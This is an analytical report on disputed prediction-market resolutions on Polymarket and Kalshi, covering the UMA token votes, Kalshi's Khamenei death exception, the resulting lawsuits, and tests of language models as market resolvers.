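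Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed the overall outcomes, and he may well be right about that sample. Someone who honestly believes the answer is No will also tend both to buy No and to vote No, so the match between bets and votes does not prove that the bets came first. A court would not accept either point, though, from a judge who owned shares in the defendant. Polymarket replied that voters who get it wrong lose tokens, which deters them from voting against "a verifiable outcome". But voters lose tokens for disagreeing with the majority, and a few large holders can form a majority. In May 2026 all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million, less than the lowest estimate of trading in the Strategy contract.

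Polymarket also says that only 0.21 per cent of its markets went to a UMA vote over twelve months. That figure shows how rarely a typical market reaches a vote, but not how much money is in dispute. Market Briefs reports that close to 2,000 contracts were disputed in the past year, with roughly $5 billion at stake.

Nobody has publicly established how many of the people who voted on the Strategy market held No shares. Some traders asserted that the voters and the No holders were the same people. A month earlier, the professional trader Domer had complained that the largest voter was now UMA Rocks, a pool that pays token holders to hand over their votes and whose members trade on Polymarket. The voters' holdings matter less than they otherwise would because a clarification was in place, which gave voters without bets the same reason to choose No.

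Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, admitted in March 2026 that dispute resolution was "messy" and said fixes were coming, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. Eigen Labs, which had been working on a replacement with Polymarket and Risk Labs, told Bloomberg that the project is paused. Polymarket's newer contracts still connect to UMA, as OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes.

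### The lawsuit

On 3 July 2026 two holders of Yes shares, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued in the Supreme Court of the State of New York, a trial court despite its name. The defendants are Coplan, the marketing chief Matthew Modabber, and the two companies that do business as Polymarket (The Defiant, *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege breach of contract, breach of the implied covenant of good faith, unjust enrichment, and deceptive practices and false advertising under New York's consumer law. They want the dollar per share they say Polymarket owed them, further damages, and an injunction.

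The plaintiffs call the sale "a proven, unambiguous event" in their complaint, quoted in *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (The Block, 2026). They base their advertising claim on this, arguing that Polymarket's promise to resolve markets by pre-defined rules is misleading if it can add a confirmation requirement to a market this objective.

Polymarket had not responded publicly when The Defiant reported the suit, and no answer or ruling was known by early December 2026. In its defence, Polymarket could cite its terms of use, which disclaim responsibility for "any disputes related to the resolution of any Contracts". It could also argue that the token vote was somebody else's decision, although UMA's record of never opposing a clarification would weaken that argument.

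New York courts lean towards the text, which helps the plaintiffs only if that text is the one they traded on. If the note became part of the contract, they lose under its plain meaning, so much of the case may depend on whether Polymarket had the power to add the note and used that power in good faith. The plaintiffs can also ask the court to read any unclear term against its author, who is the defendant in this suit. They did not have that advantage before UMA's voters.

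## The Khamenei market: a written exception that traders say they did not see

Kalshi's own staff, not token holders, decide who gets paid, under contract terms that the company files with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In one of its markets, traders bet on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Supreme Leader of Iran by a given date. US and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026, but traders who had bet on Yes did not get $1 a share, because the terms contained an exception for death. Kalshi had written this exception in advance, whereas Polymarket added the decisive sentence in the Strategy market after the event. The traders complain that they never saw Kalshi's exception.

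### How Kalshi decides an outcome

Every Kalshi contract names its source agencies, the organizations whose information determines the result. For a football game they might be the league and the Associated Press. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that after the market closes, the company applies the contract's rules to the source's data, which takes anywhere from an hour to more than twelve. An internal markets team makes the decision. Traders can submit a "Request to Settle", but *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (Shepstone, 2026) describes this as only a suggestion.

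Hard cases can go to the Outcome Review Committee, a part of Kalshi's board whose decisions are binding. A standard clause in Kalshi's contracts lets the exchange start a review "at its sole discretion", but traders have no such right. Kalshi can also decide that an outcome cannot be determined and settle at the last traded price, as it did in the Cardi B market.

No independent body hears appeals of Kalshi's decisions. In January 2026, Kalshi misgraded bets on how many games American football teams would win. People who had bet on the San Francisco 49ers to win more than 10.5 games got only their stakes back, although the team had won 12. According to Shepstone, Kalshi paid them in full after a journalist's coverage drew more than a million views. The rule and the source were both clear, so the weakness was that nobody outside the company checked the staff's work. Kalshi has less reason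 than a UMA voter to favor one answer because it collects fees whichever side wins, but an affiliate, Kalshi Trading, trades on the exchange.

### From the first strikes to the settlement

Kalshi opened the market around 8 January 2026 under the title "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", with separate contracts for 1 March, 1 April and later dates. According to a summary on the trading page, the first contract would resolve to Yes "if Ali Khamenei leaves office before March 1, 2026". *Class Action Complaint* (Risch and Gliksman, 2026) quotes this wording and puts total trading across all the dates at about $54 million.

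*Kalshi's Botched Khamenei Market Could Be A Problem For Its Wall Street* (O'Boyle, 2026) quotes the exception from the market's full terms. Under those terms, if Khamenei "leaves solely because they have died", Kalshi bases the payouts on "the last traded price (prior to the death)". If there is no such price, or Kalshi thinks it unfair, the Outcome Review Committee decides on a fair allocation.

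The strikes began soon after midnight New York time on a Saturday, and unconfirmed reports of Khamenei's death followed. Kalshi kept the market open and displayed it on its front page. It also posted on X that the odds of his being out had "surged to 68%".

Kalshi then tried to explain the exception and made things worse. In its first note, it told traders that it would settle the market at the last price before "confirmed reports" of the death. Nobody had confirmed the death yet, so traders could push up the price on rumors and then be paid at that higher price. The trader Domer complained that Kalshi had "turned a non-death market into an actual death market". In a second note, Kalshi moved the cut-off back to the time of death and blamed the confusion on "grammatical ambiguity".

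Kalshi halted trading at 2:59 pm and announced the settlement at 10:06 pm. It used prices from one minute before the strikes, according to Particle's *Kalshi Sets Pre-Death Payout Rule After Khamenei Bet Dispute*. The 1 March contract settled at about 2 cents and the 1 April contract at 29 cents. In a second *Class Action Complaint*, Golan (2026) calls Kalshi's explanations contradictory, partly because Kalshi told him both that his shares had settled at 29 cents and that the price at 1:14 am was 2 cents. The two figures probably differ because Golan held April shares and 2 cents was the price of the March ones.

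Kalshi also refunded all fees and covered traders' losses, which its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said cost the company $2.2 million. Its email to users that night had promised less. People who bought after the death would get back what they had paid, but those who bought earlier would receive only the price before the death, even if they had paid more. Mansour wrote the next day that nobody had lost money. Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that some traders posted receipts showing losses, and that a Kalshi employee replied that the reimbursements had arrived as separate credits.

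### What happened to $100

The table shows the results for three people who each spent $100 on Yes shares. It uses illustrative purchase prices and the settlement prices given above, 2 and 29 cents, and omits fees. The last column assumes that Kalshi covered every loss, as Mansour said.

| Purchase | Shares | If death had counted as Yes | Under the exception | After reimbursement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
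| 1 March contract at 10 cents, before the strikes | 1,000 | $1,000 | $20 | $100 |
| 1 April contract at 25 cents, before the strikes | 400 | $400 | $116 | $116 |
| 1 March contract at 50 cents, on the rumors | 200 | $200 | $4 | $100 |

The reimbursements largely removed the traders' losses, so the remaining dispute is about the winnings they had expected, which would ordinarily have come from other traders. Someone who held No against the April buyer's 400 shares, at 75 cents each, had $300 at stake. That person received $284 under the exception and would have received nothing if death had counted as Yes. Some No holders may have read the terms and relied on them.

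### Contracts on war and assassination

Mansour's main defense of the exception is that it stops people from profiting from a death. He also wrote that contracts that pay out on a death are "not allowed for U.S. regulated entities", but the law does not clearly support a claim that strong.

Section 5c(c)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act lets the CFTC prohibit event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The agency's regulation, section 40.11, adopted in 2011, reads more like a flat ban on listing them. Lawyers disagree about whether the public-interest test still applies under the regulation. One expert in commodity futures law told InGame, a trade publication, that there is "no real textual difference" between the listed categories, which suggests that war contracts should face the same test as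 gaming contracts.

Neither list includes death as such. An 85-year-old ruler can die of natural causes, and a contract that pays out if he does would not obviously involve assassination or war. An exception for killings alone might have been enough, but the broader exception is easier to apply because Kalshi does not have to establish the cause of death before paying anyone.

Other platforms open to Americans had no such exception. Breen found that Gemini, which the CFTC also regulates, had contracts on whether Khamenei would *remain* Supreme Leader, and settled them as No after he died. PredictIt, which operates under a CFTC no-action letter, paid Yes on a contract on whether he would leave office by 1 May. This doesn't prove that their contracts were lawful, since the CFTC may have chosen not to act against them. But it makes it hard to argue that every US platform needed an exception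 like Kalshi's.

Polymarket's international platform also paid Yes, after traders had argued over whether there was a consensus of credible reporting before its 28 February deadline.

Kalshi had filed its terms with the CFTC, but exchanges usually certify for themselves that a new contract complies with the law and then list it without asking for approval. The filing is good evidence that the exception existed, but not that the regulator endorsed it or that customers knew about it.

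The CFTC (2026) proposed a rule on prediction markets in June. The proposal's background section covers the 2011 regulation and the agency's 2023 attempt to block Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress. A federal court ruled for Kalshi in 2024, holding that the contracts involved neither gaming nor illegal activity. Courts are divided over how far federal commodity law reaches. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit allowed Nevada to apply its gambling laws to Kalshi's sports contracts, in direct conflict with the Third Circuit, as Proskauer's *Hedge or Bet?* (2026) explains.

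### The traders' case and Kalshi's reply

Adam Risch and Yonatan Gliksman sued in a federal court in California on 5 March 2026, and Itay Golan sued in New York on 24 March. Both proposed class actions allege breach of contract, bad faith and deceptive conduct. The plaintiffs argue that Kalshi promised to pay if Khamenei left office, put the exception where ordinary users would not see it, and never properly explained how it chose the settlement price. Risch and Gliksman add that death was the most foreseeable way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office, especially with a US fleet nearby. They also allege that Kalshi added a prominent warning to the page only after the strikes began.

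Kalshi disputes the allegations. Chepkova (2026), in *'Khamenei Out' Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi*, reports Mansour as saying that the exception was in the terms from the start and appeared both on the market page and in the CFTC filings. He argued that changing the settlement afterwards would have undermined trust in the exchange. He also defended offering the market, since rulers sometimes leave office for reasons other than death.

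The plaintiffs allege, only "upon information and belief", that the exception may not have been accessible from the trading page on 18 February, when Risch first bought. Saved copies of the page should show whether it was. Kalshi will find it harder to dispute its own email, in which it conceded that many users "did not have a full understanding of the rules".

Market prices are better evidence of what traders understood. Under the exception, a Yes share paid $1 if Khamenei left office alive, nothing if he stayed, and roughly its current price if he died. Suppose that, before the deadline, he had a 5 per cent chance of leaving office alive and a 20 per cent chance of dying. Someone who had read only the headline would value a share at 25 cents. Someone who knew the exception would value it at the price P that satisfies P = 0.05 + 0.20P, which is 6.25 cents. In general, the fair price is the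 chance that he leaves alive divided by the chance that he does not die.

The April contract stood at 29 cents just before the strikes. For a buyer who knew the exception, that price implied a 29 per cent chance that Khamenei would resign, flee or fall from power within about a month, provided he did not die first. That seems high for a man who had ruled since 1989. Some informed buyers may have planned to resell to people who hadn't read the terms, but much of the money seems to have come from buyers who went by the headline. If so, the exception also failed to keep bets on his death from affecting the payouts, because the price before the strikes already reflected them.

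The evidence from that day is less helpful to the plaintiffs. Gliksman paid about 6 cents for March shares at 2:51 pm, when reports of Khamenei's death were circulating widely. If most traders had expected his death to pay $1, the price should have been much higher, unless hardly anyone believed the reports. Risch has a stronger claim because he bought on 18 February, before any strikes or clarifications.

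Kalshi's promotion of the market also weakens its position. Next Event Horizon's *One Final(?) Look At Iran Prediction Markets* notes that the company kept advertising the market that morning while knowing how it would settle, and had not originally planned to refund the fees, which O'Boyle puts at around $500,000. A court considering good faith would probably give this conduct more weight than the exception.

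Truth in Advertising, a consumer group that tracks such litigation, still listed both suits as pending in early October 2026.

### Which text is the contract?

The exception clearly stated that Yes would not pay $1 if Khamenei left office only because he died. It was less clear about which price to use instead, because the exact time of death was unknown. Kalshi used the price before the strikes, which was sensible because later prices reflected news of the attack, but the terms did not specify this.

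The summary and the exception hardly conflict. The summary gives the general rule, the exception qualifies it, and courts normally give effect to both. A language model given the full terms would have little trouble reaching Kalshi's answer. Given only the title and summary, it would answer Yes, which would be a correct reading of that text. Someone therefore has to decide which documents count before the AI system starts, and in this dispute that decision matters more than skill in interpretation.

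The plaintiffs could try to remove the exception from the contract by arguing that it defeated customers' reasonable expectations, or ask the court to read any conflict against Kalshi as the drafter. Their deception claims require neither argument, because a headline can mislead even when the terms beneath it are clear and binding. In late 2025, a federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss claims over DraftKings' "risk-free" bets, although the terms set out the limits. The same court rejected a similar claim about "no sweat" bets as puffery, according to Steptoe's *The Expanding Role of Consumer Protection Laws in Prediction Markets Litigation*. Kalshi's summary looks more like "risk-free" because it stated specifically when the market would pay. However, the New Jersey ruling only allowed the claims to proceed, and it applied another state's law.

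Kalshi was probably right not to pay $1, but its customers still have a fair complaint about how it sold the contract. Kalshi would pay any damages for misleading them, whereas settling the market at $1 would have taken the money from No holders who had done nothing wrong.

A few words in the summary would have prevented most of this. In its terms for another contract about leaving office, Kalshi states that death "does NOT satisfy the Payout Criterion". That rule differs from the one in the Khamenei market, since a death alone would not make Yes pay anything, but its wording is hard to misread.

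Two days after the strikes, Kalshi filed an amendment to Rule 6.3 of its rulebook. It lets Kalshi settle at the last price before death whenever a contract's main subject dies, and halt trading if it reasonably believes a death has occurred or is imminent. That should prevent another day of trading on rumors. But the rulebook is even further from the trading page than the contract terms were, so the amendment does little for people who read only the headline. Mansour also promised to display death exceptions more prominently in similar markets.

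## The Zelensky suit, the Iran peace deal and Venezuela's election: undefined words and conflicting sources

In the Khamenei market, the decisive words were clear, but many traders had not read them. In three disputes on Polymarket, traders on both sides had read the rules closely and still reached opposite answers. The Zelensky rules left their key word undefined, the Iran rules defined their main term at some length, and the Venezuela rules named two sources that later disagreed. UMA's token holders decided all three disputes.

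### What counts as a suit?

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has dressed in military style since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. When a reporter at the White House asked him in February 2025 why he was not wearing a suit, he said he would wear a *kostium* after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* points out that the Ukrainian word can also mean a uniform or any coordinated outfit. Polymarket listed several contracts on whether he would wear a suit. In April, Yes shares in one of them cost about 6 cents, because traders were more or less betting on whether the war would end.

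The disputed contract ran from 22 May to 30 June 2025 and drew $242 million in trading. It would resolve Yes if authentic photos or video of Zelensky "wearing a suit" in that period appeared before the deadline. The full rules, which Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces, name "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source and do not define a suit.

On 24 June, Zelensky wore a black jacket, black trousers and a collared shirt without a tie to a NATO summit in The Hague. The jacket and trousers seemed to be made of the same fabric, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, but the cut was less traditional than a classic Western suit's. He had worn the same outfit in Berlin in May, and UMA had ruled in an earlier contract that it was not a suit.

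The Oxford Learner's Dictionary definition of a suit supports Yes, because it requires a jacket with trousers or a skirt in matching cloth but not a tie. Ordinary usage is less clear, since many people picture a business suit when they hear the word. Traders on the No side said in DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* that the jacket was too stylised to count.

The press mostly wrote "suit". An anonymous brief for the losing side, *The Fraudulent Resolution of the Polymarket “Zelenskyy Suit” Market*, lists about fifty descriptions of the outfit. The BBC and the New York Post both used "suit" in headlines. Reuters used "suit-style jackets" and the New York Times used "suit jacket", which are not quite the same as "suit". The list is padded with social media accounts and minor websites, but even without them, most of the reporting supported Yes.

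How much this matters depends on what the source clause was for. If press reports were only evidence of what Zelensky wore, they added nothing to the photographs, and the voters had to decide for themselves what a suit is. If the reporters' choice of word was meant to settle the question, the voters only had to read the coverage. Calvin Hamilton, a member of UMA's community, took the second view and told the others that the rules "ask if the media believes it is a suit". He has some support from an earlier contract, which used the images as its source, according to the market-tracking site Struct. The change to press reporting may therefore have been deliberate, but it may also have been boilerplate, since Polymarket uses the same phrase in many contracts.

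Traders proposed resolving the market as Yes, others disputed the proposals, and the token holders rejected Yes every time. Some accounts, including a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, wrongly say that the market first resolved Yes and then changed to No. In the disputes of 25 and 30 June, about 93 per cent of the voting power chose "No Suit Yet", and in a third dispute on 4 July, after the deadline, 93 per cent chose No, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. On 1 July Polymarket had posted a note that a consensus of credible reporting "has not confirmed" a suit, Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* reports. But an account with Polymarket's name on it had posted "President Zelenskyy in a suit last night", according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*. Polymarket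 relabelled the account as community-run. The market closed as No on 8 July.

The No side's best argument was consistency, since UMA had already ruled on the same clothes. But if the answer depended on press consensus, the earlier ruling did not apply. Few journalists had written about the Berlin outfit, while dozens wrote about the one in The Hague, so the same clothes could count as a suit in June even though they had not in May. The market's purpose helped the No side a little, because the war was still going on, but the rules did not mention the war, and some Yes buyers had been betting all along that Zelensky would satisfy the wording without meaning to.

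Yes was a somewhat better answer than No, mainly because of the source clause. Yes shares never rose above 20 cents in the last days. Polymarket Guide suggests that the vocal Yes supporters were newcomers who did not know UMA's past decisions. That may be right, but the price only shows how traders expected UMA to vote.

The dispute was over what "suit" meant and who had the authority to decide, not over what Zelensky wore, which anyone could see in the photographs. Polymarket could have defined a suit as a matching jacket and trousers, with or without a tie, which would probably have made the answer Yes. Or it could have required both the BBC and Reuters to call the outfit a suit, which would probably have made the answer No, because Reuters called it "suit-style". Either rule would have been fair to traders who knew it in advance. Even after the Berlin appearance, Polymarket had almost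 four weeks to announce whether that outfit counted.

### A peace deal with a definition

Polymarket was more careful in a series of contracts on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by various dates in 2026. To count, an agreement had to "explicitly indicate" that hostilities between the two countries had ended or would permanently cease. The rules excluded temporary agreements, including any temporary extension of the two-week ceasefire announced in April. According to The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, a signed treaty or a definitive public confirmation by both governments would count, but statements about progress in negotiations would not.

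On 14 June, a day before one of the deadlines, Pakistan's prime minister announced a deal his government had helped mediate. He said both sides had declared the "immediate and permanent termination of military operations on all fronts". President Trump confirmed the deal the same day, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council then confirmed that the two countries had finalized a memorandum of understanding. Trump signed it in Versailles and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it in Tehran on 17 June, according to *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026).

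The lack of signatures on 15 June was a weak objection, because the rules accepted public confirmation instead. It had some force because, in the text that Axios' *READ* (2026) published, the two countries end the war "by signing this MOU". So on 15 June they had agreed to end the war but had not formally ended it. But the rules also covered an agreement that hostilities "will permanently cease", and a finalized promise to end them seems to fit that.

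The No side's other objection was that the deal was temporary. The broadcaster DW called it an interim agreement, and critics described it as a 60-day ceasefire. But the 60 days in the memorandum apply to negotiating a "final deal" and to free passage through the Strait of Hormuz. The end of military operations has no expiry date. Still, the final deal was supposed to "confirm the permanent termination of the war", and the two sides had left most of the nuclear and sanctions questions to it. Someone who read only the words "permanent peace deal" would probably have expected the final deal, not a memorandum promising one. Polymarket later listed a contract on whether the UN Security Council would endorse the final deal, and the contract's rules, which Struct reproduces, treat that deal as separate from the June memorandum.

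The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that more than 99 per cent of the voting power had backed Yes by the morning of 17 June. The United States released the deal's text only that day, so many voters had probably relied on the public statements. These were good evidence for Yes, since both governments had confirmed a deal and Pakistan's announcement closely matched the wording of the rules. UMA also penalises minority votes, which encourages voters to side with the expected majority. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports that Omer Agniyahu, a trader who lost about $2,300 on No, calculated that seven voters held 50.3 per cent of the voting power and all chose Yes.

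The 15 June contract resolved Yes. Struct also showed the contracts for 30 June, 31 July and 31 December at 100 per cent Yes. It showed the same price for a separate contract on whether the two countries would *sign* an agreement by 15 June. That price is hard to explain, given the signatures on 17 June, unless the contract defined signing loosely. Another Polymarket contract on the memorandum counted officially issued electronic signatures.

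Trading on the series totalled about $345 million when the dispute began and grew to $479 million. The 15 June contract alone grew from $66 million to $177 million, so well over half of its trading seems to have come after the announcement, when people were largely betting on the vote.

Trump told reporters on 17 June that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them", and fighting resumed about two weeks after the announcement. The contract was about what the agreement indicated, not how long the peace would last, so the renewed fighting doesn't prove the No side right, though its traders may feel that it does. An adjudicator should also avoid judging the deal in hindsight, for the reason the UK Supreme Court gave in the chalet case.

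People knew roughly what the governments had announced, and the rules explained what "permanent" required. The main doubt was whether an open-ended halt to the war, attached to a 60-day timetable for nearly everything else, met that requirement. The wording favoured Yes, but that answer was much less certain than 99 per cent. The definition avoided an argument about the meaning of "peace" but created new ones about "temporary" and "definitive".

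A better rule would have covered partial deals, since wars often stop with one. It could have counted any agreement signed by both governments before the deadline that ends hostilities with no expiry date, even if other issues remain open. Under that rule, the 15 June contract would have resolved No and the 30 June contract Yes.

No drafter can foresee every form a deal might take, and there is some evidence that disputes are hard to predict from wording. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed Polymarket events and asked them to predict which would be disputed. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from outside developments, such as conflicting reports and late confirmation.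 This may still be consistent with the link that the Free Systems study found between flawed rules and disputes, because a flaw can raise the risk of a dispute without making individual disputes predictable. The models tested were also from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Two sources and two winners

Venezuela held a presidential election on 28 July 2024. Under Polymarket's contracts on the winner, the "primary resolution source" was official information from Venezuela, but "a consensus of credible reporting" would "also suffice". The electoral council (CNE) declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won with 51.2 per cent. According to Rekt's *Hedging Bets*, the opposition published more than 24,000 voting receipts that it said showed a 30-point victory for its candidate, Edmundo González.

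Maduro's price rose to 95 per cent after the official announcement, and Polymarket at first showed him as the winner, according to the Spanish-language site CriptoNoticias. The price then slid for a week while traders argued over the words "primary" and "however". On 5 August, UMA's voters chose González. Traders had bet about $6 million.

Maduro was the better answer under the market's wording. "Also suffice" suggests that either source is enough alone, but if the two disagree, the rules then produce two winners. The sources have to be ranked, and only the word "primary" does that. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a blog post from the week of the dispute, also leans toward Maduro, even though its author thought the official result was almost certainly faked.

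The case for González is that "wins" means getting the most votes, and the CNE's announcement was only evidence of who did. If so, an adjudicator could disbelieve the announcement. A forecast of who gets the most votes is also more useful than a forecast of what a government will announce. This argument is weaker because fraud was foreseeable. Maduro had traded at around 75 to 80 per cent before the result even though exit polls pointed the other way, so many traders were probably betting on the announcement.

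UMA's voters could also have waited. The rules allowed until 31 December for the result to become known, but they settled the market eight days after the election.

Other forecasting sites gave the opposite answer. Manifold asked whom the CNE would declare the winner, which left little room for dispute. Metaculus resolved to Maduro even though its wording, "official results" from the CNE "or other credible sources", was much closer to Polymarket's. UMA's own decisions are also hard to reconcile with each other. In 2024, its voters preferred press reporting to an official announcement, but a year later, in the suit market, they went against most of the press.

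In the Venezuelan market, it was unclear both who had received more votes and whether "wins" meant receiving more votes or being declared the winner. Polymarket handled both problems better in its contract on the 2024 US presidential election, which would resolve when the Associated Press, Fox News and NBC had all called the race for the same candidate. If they never agreed, it would resolve to whoever was inaugurated on 20 January 2025, according to UMA's *U.S. Presidential Election* (2024). A similar fallback in the Venezuelan contract would have paid out on Maduro, who was sworn in the same month, but it would have turned the contract into a bet on who kept power. A platform that wants traders to bet on the votes has to specify whose count it will trust if the official one is not credible.

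### A website that was a day late

Naming a single source avoids conflicts between sources. But that source may still not match the event traders have in mind, and people with money at stake have a reason to tamper with it.

In November 2025, Polymarket users bet on the date when the US government shutdown would end. Shares in the 12 November outcome reached 97 cents that evening, before Trump signed the funding bill at about 9:30 pm, then fell to 72 cents by 11 pm and 1 cent at midnight. The contract depended on when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, *announced* that the government was not shut down, and OPM did not update its website until 13 November. Squiffs and Capozzalo (2025), in *End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama*, put trading at $30 million over four days.

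a16z crypto describes the losers as traders who had correctly predicted the end of the shutdown and lost to "a website admin's delay". They had predicted the shutdown correctly, but the contract was about the announcement. None of the three questions was really in doubt: the meaning of the rule was clear, the date of the update was known, and the one fitted the other. Unlike the confirmation requirement in the Strategy market, this one was in the rules from the start. Polymarket also put up a banner telling people to "Read the rules" while they were still trading, and it matched the original text.

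The rule was still a poor one for people who wanted to bet on the shutdown itself. It allowed for early announcements but not late ones. In an example that Struct reproduces, if OPM announced on 10 November that the government would reopen on the 11th, the answer would be the 10th. Polymarket could have used the date the funding bill became law, as long as OPM confirmed the reopening within two days, or it could have used ranges of several days instead of single dates. A related contract with about $40 million in trading, listed in Accrue's *When will the Government shutdown end?*, used ranges such as 8 to 11 November, so a one-day delay could change the answer only at the edge of a range.

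## Language models tested on prediction markets already resolved

Several groups have tested how a language model would settle prediction markets by running it on markets that have already resolved. The tester gives the model the rules, supplies evidence or lets it search for some, and compares its answer with the official one. The share of matching answers is the agreement rate, which most testers call accuracy. That name is fair when the question is a football score. But in a market like the one on Zelensky's suit, the official answer is itself disputed, and a model that read the rules better than UMA's voters would be marked wrong.

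### UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot

UMA has been trying to automate the work of its proposers. Its first prototype, from about 2024, scraped websites and was right only about 60 per cent of the time. The main obstacle was finding reliable information, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025).

The second attempt, the Optimistic Truth Bot, started in March 2025 as a single call to Perplexity, an AI search service. Some of its answers contained invented facts, so UMA divided the work among several parts, described in a technical post (UMA, 2025). A router sorts each market into prices, sports or everything else. For prices and sports, one solver writes a short program that gets the figure directly from a data provider, such as the crypto exchange Binance. For everything else, another solver searches the web through Perplexity and has to cite its sources, and a filter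 deletes any sentence without a link. If the router's classification is uncertain, both solvers run.

An overseer then checks the answer's format and dates, looks for known patterns of hallucination, and compares the answer with the market price. If the price implies at least an 85 per cent chance of the opposite outcome, the overseer rejects the answer and sends the question back with a hint about what to fix. After four failed rounds it marks the market "Too Early", waits five minutes and starts again. The bot can answer Yes, No, 50–50 or Too Early.

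The price check is an easy way to catch a faulty data feed, but it is a bad feature in an adjudicator of unclear contracts. In the Strategy market, Yes fell below one cent within seconds of Polymarket's note. From then on, the overseer would have rejected a Yes answer, however good the solver's reasons. It would have done the same in the suit market whenever Yes traded at 15 cents or less. Those prices largely reflected how traders expected UMA to vote, so a bot with this rule can't serve as an independent check on the voters. The bot also runs only after a human has proposed an answer, because UMA treats the proposal as a sign that evidence exists.

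By the time UMA (2025) announced the bot in June 2025, it had processed more than 3,000 markets with about 78 per cent accuracy, or 95 per cent excluding 50–50 and Too Early results. The bot was right 99.3 per cent of the time on sports and asset prices. It was right only 72 per cent of the time on "mention markets", which ask whether or how often someone will say a certain word, because it had to find the right video and a decent transcript.

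UMA attributes the gap between 78 and 95 per cent to caution, since the bot avoids any answer it cannot fully defend. This explanation only works if the 95 per cent leaves out the markets where the bot held back. If it does, and if the lower figure counts every such market as an error, the bot gave a definite answer in about 82 per cent of markets (0.78 ÷ 0.95) and waited in the other 18 per cent. That would be a decent record, because traders lose some time when an answer is late but lose their stake when it is wrong. UMA gives no breakdown that would confirm these figures.

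The comparison with humans is less reliable, because the human figure measures how often answers go undisputed rather than how often they are right. UMA reports that 98.2 per cent of human proposals go through without a dispute. It also reports that more than 80 per cent of disputes are about timing, which leaves about 0.4 per cent of proposals challenged on substance. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, presents the 98.2 per cent as the accuracy of human answers. But an undisputed answer may be wrong, since somebody has to notice the error and risk $750 to challenge it, and a disputed answer may be right.

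In July 2025 the bot was only shadowing human proposers and posting its recommendations on X, and UMA does not appear to have announced since then that the bot proposes answers on the blockchain. To do so in markets that UMA and Polymarket restrict to whitelisted proposers, it would need an approved address. When it gives a definite answer, it roughly matches the 95 per cent standard for joining the whitelist. Even with an approved address, it would not have decided the disputes over Strategy or the suit, because UMA's stated goal is that "AI proposes and humans decide", and disputed answers would still go to the token holders.

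### GPT-4o on heavily traded markets

Chainlink Labs, whose parent network supplies outside data to smart contracts, ran a similar test with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* covers 1,660 Polymarket outcomes from markets with more than $100,000 each in trading. The system rewrote each question with explicit dates, then retrieved whole web pages instead of search excerpts. GPT-4o reasoned from those pages to an answer.

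GPT-4o matched the official outcome 89.3 per cent of the time. It reached 99.7 per cent on sports, where an official body publishes the final score, 85.0 per cent on cryptocurrency and 84.3 per cent on politics. The harder questions often required the model to put events in order or count them over a period, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. Web pages rarely contain such counts, and GPT-4o was poor at working out whether a page was written before or after the event. Adding dates to the question helped. These are mostly difficulties in establishing facts, which better search and better models should reduce, and they are little evidence of how GPT-4o would read a badly written rule.

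The results may also overstate the model's ability. In a Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) points out that Chainlink did not remove markets whose outcomes GPT-4o might have seen in training. Heavily traded markets also tend to get a lot of press coverage, which makes evidence easy to find.

### Disputed markets only

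Disputes are too rare to have much effect on a model's average accuracy. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes and 159,447 proposals in Polymarket's blockchain records, a rate of about 1 per cent. A model could agree with 99 per cent of official answers and still get every disputed market wrong.

Wen and colleagues, who had little success predicting disputes from the wording of the rules, also tested models on a set of only disputed markets. Of 558 markets that users had disputed by late October 2025, they kept the 259 that had reached a final result. They asked five models to search the web and settle each market under Polymarket's rules. They ran each model three times per market and used its majority answer.

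| Model | Agreement with the final result | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% (232 markets) | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% (231) | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% (228) | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% (203) | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% (185) | 86.10% |

Only four markets separate the top three models, so their order is not meaningful. The last column measures stability, which matters because the losing side will want a rerun if it might change the answer. GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in more than a third of the markets. Stability is not evidence of good judgment, though. The search version of GPT-4o was far more consistent across reruns than the ordinary version, but it agreed with the official result less often.

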